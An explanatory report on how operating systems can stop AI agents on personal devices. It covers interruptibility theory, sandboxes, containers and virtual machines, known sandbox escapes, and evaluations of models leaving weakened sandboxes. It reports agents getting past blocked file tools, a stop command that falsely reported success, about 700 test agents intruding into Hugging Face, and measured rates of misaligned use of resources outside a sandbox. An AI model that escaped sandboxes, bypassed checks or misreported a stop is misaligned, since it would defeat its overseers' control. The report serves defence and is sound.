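# Stopping AI Agents on Personal Devices Through the Operating System

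## What has to stop when an agent is stopped

An AI agent is a program that lets an AI model take actions through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits for the next question, an agent takes a task and repeatedly chooses a step, carries it out and reads the result, until it finishes or needs something from the user. Many agents now run on people's own laptops and phones, where they start other programs, change files and use online accounts. Examples include the programming assistants Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google.

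A user may want to stop an agent because it has misread a request, or because it is following an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page or an email, an attack called prompt injection. The operating system (Windows, macOS, Linux, Android or iOS) is an obvious place to stop it, because every program on the device runs under it. But what the user thinks of as "the agent" usually consists of several programs, some files, a few keys to online accounts and a model on someone else's server, and closing a window may deal with only one of these.

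### The parts of a local agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. Stopping an agent requires a slightly more detailed list.

The model is a trained neural network that takes in and produces text. It cannot access files by itself. The harness is the software around it. Anthropic uses that word for the instructions and guardrails that the model works under, while *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) uses it for the running program that carries out the model's tool calls. The second meaning is more useful for stopping an agent because an operating system can end a program but not an instruction. A local agent is one whose harness runs on the user's device, even if the model runs elsewhere.

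Tools are the operations the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file, running a shell command, or sending an email. Some are part of the harness, while others are separate programs or online services that it connects to through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools and data.

A process is a running program with its own memory and an identifying number. It can start child processes, which can start their own, and together they form a process tree. When the model requests a shell command, the harness starts a child process to run it. A child can keep running after its parent ends, and it is then called an orphan process.

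The kernel, the core of the operating system, starts and ends processes. An ordinary program can open a file or reach the network only by sending the kernel a request. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* breaks such a request into a subject (a user or a process), an operation (such as reading or writing) and an object (a file or a network connection). The kernel checks whether the subject may perform the operation on the object, and refuses the request if not.

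Every process runs under a user account and by default has whatever rights that account has. For agents this matters a good deal. As Li and colleagues observe, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, and it makes no difference whether the impulse came from the user, a web page or a downloaded extension. They compare this to ring 0, the most privileged level of a processor, where the kernel runs. The comparison concerns the lack of divisions inside the agent. Seen from the kernel, a local agent is still an ordinary process that the kernel can end at any moment. (An agent with administrator rights is a harder case, because it can change the operating system's own settings.)

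A permission is a rule that lets an account or a program do one thing, such as read a folder or use the microphone. Harnesses have their own permissions in addition to the kernel's. In Anthropic's desktop app, for example, the user can choose whether each action is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked.

A sandbox limits the files, network addresses and programs that a process can reach. The kernel, or some other mechanism outside the agent, enforces these limits. A sandbox does not have to cover the whole agent. In Codex, for example, it applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

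Some parts outlast any single request. A background service is a process with no window that keeps running while the user does other things. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use through messaging apps, depends on one. Its *Gateway (daemon) runbook* (2025) describes an always-on process that holds the messaging connection and a supervisor program that restarts the process after a fatal error. The saved session is a file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result in plain text on the user's disk, and the user can resume from that file later. A token is a digital key that lets a program use an online account without the password. The online service checks the token, so the local kernel cannot invalidate it.

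### One request, moment by moment

Suppose a user types "tidy my downloads folder and email me a list" into a local agent whose model runs on a company's server. Bolin's account of Codex CLI describes the basic loop. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the name of the current folder and the user's sentence. It sends the prompt over the network and waits. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, in this case to list the files in the folder. The harness starts a shell process to list them, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again.

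The model's next reply might contain a script that sorts the files into subfolders and unpacks a few archives. The harness then passes the list to an email tool, which uses the user's token to authenticate with the mail provider, and the provider's servers accept the message. The model returns a closing message, the loop ends and control goes back to the user. If the user had added "and do this every Monday", a scheduler would now also hold an entry for the task.

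The last column below gives what would remain if the user ended the harness process at that moment, and nothing else.

| Moment | Running on the device | Running elsewhere | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sent | Harness, waiting | Model, producing a reply | An untouched folder; perhaps a reply on the server that no program will act on |
| Listing files | Harness, shell | Nothing | A shell command that finishes almost at once |
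| Sorting files | Harness, shell, script, unpacking program | Nothing | A half-sorted folder, and possibly a script that continues as an orphan |
| Sending the list | Harness, email tool | Mail provider's servers | The message, if the provider has accepted it, and a valid token |
| Finished | Harness, idle; a scheduler if the task repeats | Nothing | The sorted folder, the sent list, the saved session, the token and any schedule |

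The "nothing" entries apply to designs like Codex's, in which every request includes the conversation so far, so the server does not have to remember the session. If the model ran on the laptop, it would be another local process. Agents that run entirely in the cloud are quite different.

Even in this small errand, a stop can prevent the email while the script is sorting but not a few seconds later. Real tasks also run longer, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control. The tree may also contain sub-agents, which the first agent starts to do parts of the job. When Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, delegation added processes without reducing authority, since in all 45 runs a sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder exactly when its parent could.

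### Willing to stop, and stopped regardless

Interruptibility means that an authorised person can pause or stop an agent at any point and the agent cannot prevent it. Broader definitions also include redirecting the agent and reversing what it has done. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call for the ability to stop a single action as well as the whole run, and to resume safely if the stop was a mistake. For the large networks of cooperating agents they have in mind, they add that somebody must reliably track every sub-process an agent has started or delegated. The unpacking program in the downloads folder is a small example of why sub-processes need tracking.

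"Cannot prevent it" has two readings. One concerns the agent's disposition, meaning whether it learns to resist being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going out to fetch a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the shutdowns unintentionally teach the robot to stay inside, although its designers value the outdoor work more. In the same way, an agent that expects reward from a course of action could learn to disable the button that interrupts it.

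Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that it does not look like part of the task. During an interruption a substitute policy, such as "stop moving", picks the actions. The probability of taking action a after history h then becomes

θ · I(h) · π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a|h)

where π is the normal policy, π_INT is the substitute, I(h) is the probability with which this situation calls for an interruption, and θ is a cap on the chance that the interruption takes hold. The agent counts as safely interruptible if its normal policy still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions, however often people interrupt it along the way.

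Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible under the usual conditions for convergence. It updates its estimates using the best available next action, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa is not safely interruptible because it updates using the action the agent takes, including when it is interrupted, but a small change to the update rule fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods are as easy to fix. These include the policy-gradient methods commonly used to train language models, so the result does not carry over to today's agents without further work.

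Unlike a power switch, the button may, by design, have no effect early in learning. The cap θ on the probability of interruption may have to stay below 1 during learning and only approach 1 over time, because always interrupting the agent in some situations can keep it from exploring enough to learn.

On the other reading, the operating system stops the agent, and the model's disposition is irrelevant. The kernel ends the process and gives it no more processor time, whatever the model would have output next. People who want a dependable stop on a personal computer should want this kind, but the agent's willingness to stop still matters because a forced stop cannot undo what a resisting agent arranged beforehand. However, even a perfectly willing agent can leave the sorting script running if its harness has lost track of it.

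### Anderson's three criteria

The oldest test of whether a control really works "regardless" comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. The study assumes that the opponent is a malicious user who has legitimate access to the machine and can write and run programs on it. An agent under an attacker's influence fits that description rather well.

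The answer was the reference monitor, a check on every attempt by a program to use another program, some data or a device, against a list of what that user may do. The study draws the list as a grid, with entries such as STOP and BLOCK alongside READ and WRITE, so the power to stop something was itself a right for the monitor to control. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

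1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worthless.
2. The system must always invoke it. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security machinery, and has to meet the same standard.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, shows why these requirements are hard to meet. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but for input and output the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that check suspended. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to verify.

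Li and colleagues find that rules in an agent's standing instructions, such as "never touch anything outside the downloads folder", fail all three tests. The model may not follow such a rule, so nothing guarantees that it applies to every action. The rule reaches the model in the same stream of text as web pages and file contents, where hostile text can override it. Its effect also depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect. An instruction to stop when the user says stop has the same weaknesses.

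Such rules and good habits still help. In one of the experiments, most of the tools had no protection against overwriting a file that somebody else had just changed, yet the model preserved the other person's edit in all 99 valid runs by rereading the file or adding to the end of it. This doesn't guarantee the same result in later runs, because nothing would have stopped the model from overwriting the edit.

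Moving the check from the prompt into the harness helps only with actions that go through the check. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the assigned folder, even in the most permissive mode. But in all five runs with a real model, the agent used a different tool to write a file there, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

A kernel check on file access does much better on that point, because the request goes to the kernel whichever tool it came from. An ordinary process also cannot rewrite the kernel without a security flaw or administrator rights. The kernel's main weakness is its size. Li and colleagues give sandboxes on the host computer full marks on all three criteria, but they grade "verifiable" by whether someone can check the policy in advance. Anderson set a stricter requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to test completely, and Linux has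 tens of millions of lines of source code. Researchers have proved a very small kernel, seL4, correct, but the kernels in ordinary laptops and phones fall far short of that standard. People therefore still trust a kernel check partly on experience, although it is far stronger than a prompt.

The kernel also has limited control outside the device. It can block a connection to the mail provider, but it cannot recall a message that the provider already holds.

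### Four questions to ask of any stop

Asking only whether the agent stopped is therefore too coarse, because switching off the laptop ends every process on it but leaves the mail token valid, and cancelling the token leaves the sorting script running. Four separate questions cover these cases.

An agent's own report is poor evidence that a computation has ended, so the check has to use the operating system's list of processes. Li and colleagues had each of the three assistants manage a background task in five runs. Claude Code's stop command reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running as an orphan. Codex CLI stopped precisely the intended task. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. These results apply to particular versions from 2026, and the researchers have notified the vendors.

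An agent may start again after its process ends. A supervisor like the one behind OpenClaw's gateway is there to restart a failed process. Schedules are easier to overlook. In Claude Code, a scheduled task survived when Li and colleagues resumed a session, although it did not fire in the non-interactive mode they were using. A saved session does nothing until it is resumed, but resuming it restores the conversation, and the agent can then continue the task.

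Ending an agent's process does not cancel the tokens it used or the permissions the user granted to the program, and both may still be available when the program next starts. Other programs may also hold the same keys. Under all three harnesses, a process could read secrets such as access keys from the settings of another process under the same account.

The effects of completed steps remain after an agent is stopped, and only some can be reversed. Li and colleagues point out that agents have no mechanism for making a series of steps all-or-nothing, and no consistent point to roll back to. The user can move the downloads back, given a record of where they were, but cannot unsend the email. Here it went to the user's own inbox and did no harm, but the same stop would also have come too late to prevent a message to a client.

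## Setting up the agent so that it can be stopped

How well a stop works depends a good deal on choices the user makes before the agent starts. In the downloads example, the sorting script could keep running after the harness ended because nothing marked it as part of the agent. If the agent had run under its own account, the user could have ended every process belonging to that account without having to know what the agent had started.

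A boundary around an agent can restrict what the agent reaches, and it can also group the agent's processes so that one action ends them all. People mostly choose a boundary for the restrictions, but anyone who may need to stop the agent should consider the grouping too, because some sandboxes that restrict access very well don't group processes at all.

### Six places to run an agent

| Place | What enforces the boundary | What the agent can still reach | Can one action end everything inside? | Cost in convenience |
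|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own account | Nothing separates the agent from the user's other programs | All the user's files, open programs and saved keys | Only signing out, which ends the user's own work as well | None |
| A separate account | The kernel's checks on accounts and file permissions | Folders the user shares, folders open to every account, most installed programs, the network | Yes, by ending every process under that account | Sharing folders and signing in to services again |
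| A process sandbox | The kernel, which checks requests against a policy | Whatever the policy allows | On some systems | Small, though some commands fail |
| A container | The kernel, which gives the processes their own view of files, processes and network | Shared folders, usually the network | Yes, by stopping the container | Preparing an image with the right tools |
| A virtual machine | A hypervisor, with help from the processor | Shared folders, usually the network | Yes, by switching the machine off | Memory, disk space, copying files in and out |
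| A spare computer | Separate hardware | Its own disk, the home network, any account the user signs in to | Yes, by cutting the power | A second machine to buy and maintain |

None of these places changes what a token allows the agent to do. An agent with full access to a mailbox can send mail from a virtual machine as easily as from the user's own account. "Everything inside" covers only what runs within the boundary, so a job the agent has started on a remote server continues in all six cases.

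When the agent runs under the user's own account, the process list shows its child processes among the user's other programs, such as the browser and the word processor, all with the same owner. The user has to pick out the agent's processes by hand.

A separate account for the agent is the real boundary that takes the least effort to set up. The kernel already labels each process with its owner, so an administrator can select the agent's processes by account. The account has to be a standard one, since an agent with administrator rights could give itself access to everything else. Even then the separation is imperfect. MIT lecture notes from 2026 describe file permissions as a poor way to keep two applications apart, because so many files need correct permissions and programs sometimes leave one open to every account, by accident or on purpose.

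A process sandbox attaches a policy to a process, and the processes it starts inherit that policy. The user stays in the same account with the same files. Whether the sandbox also groups the processes depends on the system:

- Windows can place them in a job object, a kernel record of a set of processes, and end the whole set with one call.
- On Linux, a sandboxing program called Bubblewrap can give them a process numbering of their own. When the first process in that numbering ends, the kernel ends the others.
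- On macOS, child processes inherit the restrictions of Seatbelt, the built-in sandbox, but the system has no command to end everything under one Seatbelt policy.

Containers extend the Linux approach. An older Unix mechanism, chroot, limits which files a process can name. But as the MIT notes explain, the process can still make many other requests to the kernel, including requests to end other programs. Containers use namespaces, which also limit the process numbers and network addresses that a process can name. An agent in its own process namespace cannot end the user's text editor because the editor has no process number in that namespace.

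Linux containers usually come with control groups, which set limits for a whole process tree. An example in teaching slides from UT Austin limits one job to 1 GiB of memory, one processor's worth of time and 128 processes. The process limit matters for stopping because a faulty program that keeps starting copies of itself can outpace a person who is ending them one by one. A time limit alone does not prevent this.

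A container shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides the real hardware between machines. On Windows and macOS, however, Linux containers need a virtual machine to supply the Linux kernel. Microsoft has made these containers easier to use on Windows with a built-in version. *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in September that this version had left preview and that companies can disable it or restrict where its images come from.

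Switching off a virtual machine immediately stops everything running inside it, whatever the agent has done to its operating system. But the disk remains, and any background service on it starts again when the machine does. A disposable virtual machine avoids this by deleting its disk when it closes.

A spare computer offers the same clean stop and shares no kernel or hypervisor with the user's main machine. People tend to undo this separation by signing in to the same cloud storage on both machines. If the agent then deletes a file on the spare computer, the synchronisation service will delete it on the main one too.

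### Why the boundary should surround the whole agent

Coding agents have built-in limits. The most systematic evidence on whether these are enough comes from Li and colleagues, who in October 2026 searched present-day agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, in 19 groups such as process control, memory and audit. Only 11 mechanisms had a counterpart that worked in essentially the same way. Another 26 had one, but its protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that could be bypassed by another route. They found no counterpart for 65.

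Most of those verdicts rest on documentation, source code and earlier papers. The researchers also tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In the scripted runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows what the harness blocks regardless of the model. In the real-model runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the actions, with five runs in each setting. The researchers judged the outcome from the container's files and processes, and counted an action as blocked only if they could confirm that the agent had attempted it.

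The experiments bore out the analysis for 16 of the 25 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven and changed the verdict for two.

Limits often applied to only one tool. In the most permissive mode, a shell command could write outside the assigned folder under all three programs, so the gap around Gemini CLI's file check was not unique to it. Similarly, Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked network addresses only when the agent used their dedicated web-fetching tools. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached an internal address, which such a check would have covered, in five out of five runs, Gemini CLI's in one, and Claude Code's in none. The model never chose to try under Claude Code, so that result doesn't show whether the harness would have blocked the attempt.

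Codex CLI is a partial exception because its two stricter modes used a kernel sandbox, whereas Claude Code relied on asking the user for approval.

Sub-agents inherited their parents' write access in 45 runs, five for each combination of the three programs and three permission modes. Giving a risky job to a sub-agent therefore adds no protection. The sub-agent needs a boundary of its own, or the parent needs a tighter one.

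In the most permissive mode, all three agents could also write to their own settings files, and Gemini CLI could do so in a stricter mode too. The experiment did not test whether the programs would adopt a change to these files, but the agents' write access is still a good reason to keep the rules somewhere the agent cannot write.

Some harnesses use a second model to approve or refuse the agent's actions. When Li and colleagues fed faulty replies to the monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the monitors blocked the action in all ten combinations, though only after one to three minutes of retries. Blocking is the right outcome when a monitor fails, but the monitor reads text the agent has written, so it is less independent than a kernel check. The researchers did not try to persuade a monitor to approve a harmful action.

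These results come from containers, one model and non-interactive mode, in which the program receives its task on the command line and nobody is at the keyboard. They show little about how well people would answer approval prompts, or how well account boundaries work on Windows or macOS. The samples are also small, and the researchers calculate that five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The scripted runs are firmer evidence for the versions they covered, because their outcome depends on the program's code. Those runs show the gaps between tools, which is enough reason to put the boundary around the whole process.

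### Agent accounts, agent workspace and MXC on Windows

Microsoft has built two overlapping sets of boundaries for agents. In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced the older set, which consists of agent accounts and the agent workspace. An agent account is a separate standard account that Windows creates for an agent. The workspace is a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where the agent can click and type while the user keeps working in the main session. The first agent to use both was Copilot Actions, which operates ordinary programs on the user's behalf.

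According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn on the agent feature, which turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. The agent can then request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In later preview versions, the user chooses for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked each time, or never allow it. The choice covers all six folders together, which is rather coarse because they hold most of what many people keep on a computer. The agent can also use programs installed for all users and open any folder that every account can open.

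The list of known issues includes some effects of having a second user on the machine. Windows would not go to sleep while a Copilot conversation was active, and on shutdown it could warn that someone else was still using the PC. On some company computers, profiles created for the agent's account remained after the conversation ended. The page's last dated update, from 5 December 2025, still describes the feature as an experimental preview that is off by default.

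The newer set is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit for developers that Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced on 2 June. The developer writes a policy listing the files and network destinations that a task needs, and MXC selects a type of container and applies the policy. Microsoft uses "container" for anything from a restricted process to a virtual machine.

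MXC left preview on 7 October 2026, the date CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) gives for version 1.0.0 of the toolkit. Two days later, Millward's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reported that the policies companies would use to manage MXC centrally were not yet available. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the website's files and read the production server's configuration, but it cannot change that configuration, even if the model selects that as the quickest fix, and it cannot change the policy that sets these limits.

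Process isolation, the lighter of the two forms that Microsoft announced for early release, is a process sandbox. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) describes how it works, based on the source code of the June preview. MXC gives the sandboxed program a security identity with almost no access, then adds the permissions in the policy. It creates the process suspended and attaches the remaining restrictions before letting it run, so the program never executes an instruction without them. The process also gets fresh environment variables instead of a copy of its parent's, which often include access keys.

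The preview applied some of these restrictions through a job object, which Windows can also use to end a group of processes. Cleanup was harder on versions of Windows without the newest sandbox functions, because MXC added temporary entries to the permission lists of real files and had to remove them afterwards. It kept a record of these entries so that, if interrupted, it could finish removing them the next time it started. A forced stop may therefore end all the processes but leave some permission entries in place until MXC next starts.

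Session isolation goes further by running the work under a separate account. According to Holmwood, Windows creates the account, shares the chosen folders with it, starts a session and runs the program there. Afterwards it stops the session and removes the account. This works very well for stopping an agent, because the group of processes and the clean-up both have a defined end. Sharing a folder also shares everything beneath it, so the user should share only the project folder.

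In June, session isolation was still experimental, and Microsoft warned against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. That warning predates the general release, but developers should still check the status of the specific container type they plan to use. Ordinary users get MXC only through programs that adopt it, which by June included the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI and the Windows version of OpenClaw.

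Which part of the agent the program puts in the container also matters. MXC can hold a single tool, the harness or the entire agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding set-up in which the agent runs in the user's own session and its tool calls can run in containers. Stopping one of these containers ends the current command, but the harness outside can still start another.

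### Sandboxes on macOS and Linux

Coding agents on macOS and Linux mostly use sandboxes built into the operating system. According to Holmwood, Codex CLI uses Seatbelt on macOS and both Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Landlock restricts which files a process can open, and seccomp restricts which kinds of request it can make to the kernel. Child processes inherit both sets of restrictions, but neither Landlock nor seccomp groups the processes so that they can be stopped together.

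MXC also runs on macOS and Linux, using Seatbelt and Bubblewrap respectively by default. GitHub Copilot's local sandboxes use MXC to confine shell commands. Like Codex's sandbox, they do not confine MCP servers, so users of these sandboxes should check separately what each connected server can reach.

According to Holmwood, Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs the agent inside a full Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, with seccomp and a list of permitted network addresses as further layers of protection. Shutting down the virtual machine stops the agent and its commands together. A sandbox around the shell tool starts faster and works directly on the user's files, but the user may have to track down leftover processes after stopping the agent.

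### Choosing for two different users

Suppose a user wants an agent to sort email. The mailbox is on the provider's servers, so running the agent in a virtual machine would add work and do little to protect it. The user should pay most attention to the access token, which determines what the agent can do in the mailbox. If the provider offers a token that can read and label messages but not send or delete them, the user should choose that one and send any replies personally from drafts. The agent could still mislabel messages, but those mistakes are easy to correct.

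A separate standard account is enough for running an agent that sorts mail. The task requires neither the user's documents nor a shell, so the user can withhold both, and the account keeps the agent away from the other keys and open sessions in the main account. Ending every process under the separate account stops the agent on the computer, but its token stays valid until the user cancels it with the mail provider. It helps to find the provider's page for cancelling the token before the agent first runs.

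The other user has an agent that writes programs and runs them. The danger is mostly on the device, because nobody can predict which files the generated code will touch or how many processes it will start. Running the whole agent inside a virtual machine is worth the trouble. The user gives the virtual machine a copy of the project, no personal accounts, and network access only to the model's provider and the sites that supply software packages. The agent needs a key to use its model, but a developer can keep that key outside the virtual machine by passing requests through a small relay program, as Li and colleagues did with their test containers.

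Before the agent runs for the first time, the user saves a snapshot of the virtual machine. To stop the agent, the user switches the virtual machine off and restores the snapshot, which also removes any schedules or background services the agent has set up inside. Restoring the snapshot also deletes any later work that hasn't been copied out, so the user should regularly review the changes and copy out finished files. Someone who only runs short scripts may find this excessive and prefer a container with a limit on processes, which starts in seconds and still lets the user stop everything inside it at once.

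## How sandboxes have failed and what that does to a stop

Ending a container or a virtual machine stops an agent only if everything the agent started is still inside. In a sandbox escape, a program gets past the limits of its sandbox, usually through a flaw in the software that enforces them. Every common kind of boundary has failed this way at some time. After an escape, part of the agent's work may keep running even when the user ends the sandbox.

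### Eight flaws in four kinds of boundary

The cases below come from vendors' security advisories, the researchers who reported the flaws, and the CVE catalogue, a public list that gives each known flaw a number. They are well documented but not a representative sample.

| Boundary and year | Type of flaw | What lost its protection | Known attacks | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser: Chrome on Windows, 2025 (CVE-2025-2783) | Logic error in how the browser's processes share access to system objects | The user's account, from a web page | Yes, spying on organisations in Russia | Five days after the security company Kaspersky reported it |
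| Browser: Firefox on Windows, 2025 (CVE-2025-2857) | A similar logic error | The user's account, from a web page | None known against Firefox | Two days after Chrome's repair |
| Phone: Android, 2019 (CVE-2019-2215) | Kernel used memory it had already released | The whole phone, from one app | Yes | Within two weeks of a report by Google's own researchers |
| Phone: iPhone, 2023 (CVE-2023-32434) | Arithmetic error in the kernel | The whole phone, from one app | Yes, to install spyware | 20 days after Kaspersky made the attacks public |
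| Container: runc, which starts containers for Docker and others, 2019 (CVE-2019-5736) | Mishandled reference to an open file | Administrator control of the host | None reported at disclosure | Released with the disclosure |
| Container: Docker Desktop, 2025 (CVE-2025-9074) | Missing access check on the engine that manages containers | Other containers, and in some set-ups the user's files | None reported at disclosure | Released with the disclosure |
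| Virtual machine: QEMU, 2015 (CVE-2015-3456) | Memory overflow in a virtual floppy drive | The host computer | None known at disclosure | Released with the disclosure |
| Virtual machine: VMware ESXi and Workstation, 2025 (CVE-2025-22224) | Timing error leading to a write outside the intended memory | The host computer | Yes | Released with the disclosure |

These repair times understate how long people were exposed, because they count from the day somebody reported or published the flaw, and attackers who use a flaw usually have it earlier. Kaspersky found traces of the iPhone spyware campaign from 2019, four years before Apple's repair, although the early infections may have relied on other flaws. The floppy-drive error had been in QEMU's code since 2004. In the Android case, Linux developers had fixed the error in February 2018, but many phones still lacked the fix in the autumn of 2019.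 A repair protects only the devices that install it, so anyone who relies on a sandbox to stop an agent should install updates promptly.

Several of these errors were in supporting code, such as the code that handles messages between a browser's processes or a virtual drive that hardly anyone needed. A mistake in any of this code can let a program escape the sandbox, so Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to test completely applies to all of it.

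The Docker Desktop flaw is the most relevant to stopping an agent. According to Docker's release notes, it let a malicious container reach the engine and launch more containers. Those would have kept running if the user stopped only the original. The VMware flaw required administrator rights inside the virtual machine, which people often give an agent because they regard the machine as disposable.

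Skilled people carried out the known attacks in the table, mostly against chosen targets. That record suggested that an ordinary user with an up-to-date system had little to fear. But AI has made flaws easier to find. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and vendors use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Mozilla, for instance, has used successive Claude models to harden Firefox, and each round has left fewer bugs to find. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, but the past rarity of escapes is now less reassuring.

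### Agents that got out

The largest public case involved a company's test systems rather than a personal device. In July 2026, OpenAI was using about 1,200 agents to test its models' hacking abilities when about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The attack lasted six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR.

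Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not control the computers they ran on. OpenAI controlled those computers but did not yet know that its agents were responsible. After the stop, Hugging Face's staff still had to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

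Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The 30-minute rule seems sensible, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a delay while people argue about whether anything is wrong.

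During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### How often models use an opening

Anthropic has measured how its models behave when a sandbox has a hole in it. In one evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, the researchers deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, gives the results:

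| Model | Scenarios in which it used something from outside |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% happened between two versions of the same product released about five months apart. It matters beyond the organisations with access to Mythos because Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 share an underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), though Fable adds safeguards against misuse.

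*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) examines the behaviour in more detail. Siren, a separate evaluation, gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and placed something useful just outside. Faisal describes 26 environments, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Some scenarios added pressure, such as a deadline, but models were never told that they could leave the sandbox.

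Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from using what is there, and it counts a use as misaligned if no reasonable reading of the task allowed it. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Both kinds of rate matter to someone who wants to stop an agent, because a model that looks outside and takes nothing has done little harm, but its sandbox no longer marks the limit of where it has been.

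Every model became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when the researchers named the type of sandbox in the instructions and listed six rules about its limits, including one to stop and report when the task needed something the model lacked. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. A phrase such as "do whatever it takes on this computer" may therefore be riskier than an urgent deadline.

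The researchers also gave models a tool for reporting weaknesses and added an automatic check that reviewed actions before they ran. With the rules, the tool and the check all in place, models reached outside in no more than 3.7% of scenarios, and misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six.

Siren's sandboxes were flawed by design, so the experiment compares rules only with broken sandboxes and doesn't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any sandbox. A rule in a prompt also works only if the model follows it. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic itself cautions that these measures cannot replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

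### From a weakened test to a normal device

These percentages are not the chance that an agent will escape on somebody's laptop. That chance is roughly a product:

P(agent uses something outside) = P(an opening is within its reach) × P(it uses the opening, given that one is there)

Anthropic's tests estimate the second factor and set the first close to 1. On an updated computer with a well-configured sandbox, the first factor should be far smaller, though nobody has published a good estimate. The tests also provide little evidence about whether a model could find an unknown flaw in a sound sandbox, because the researchers supplied the weakness.

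The scenarios were deliberately tempting, and in Siren the models ran without the safeguards of released products, so ordinary use should produce lower rates. But the risk accumulates over repeated tasks. If a device had a permanent opening and an agent used it in 3.1% of tasks, independently each time, the chance of at least one use in 50 tasks would be 1 − 0.969⁵⁰, or about 79%. These assumptions are pessimistic, but a low rate per task does not justify leaving a known opening in place.

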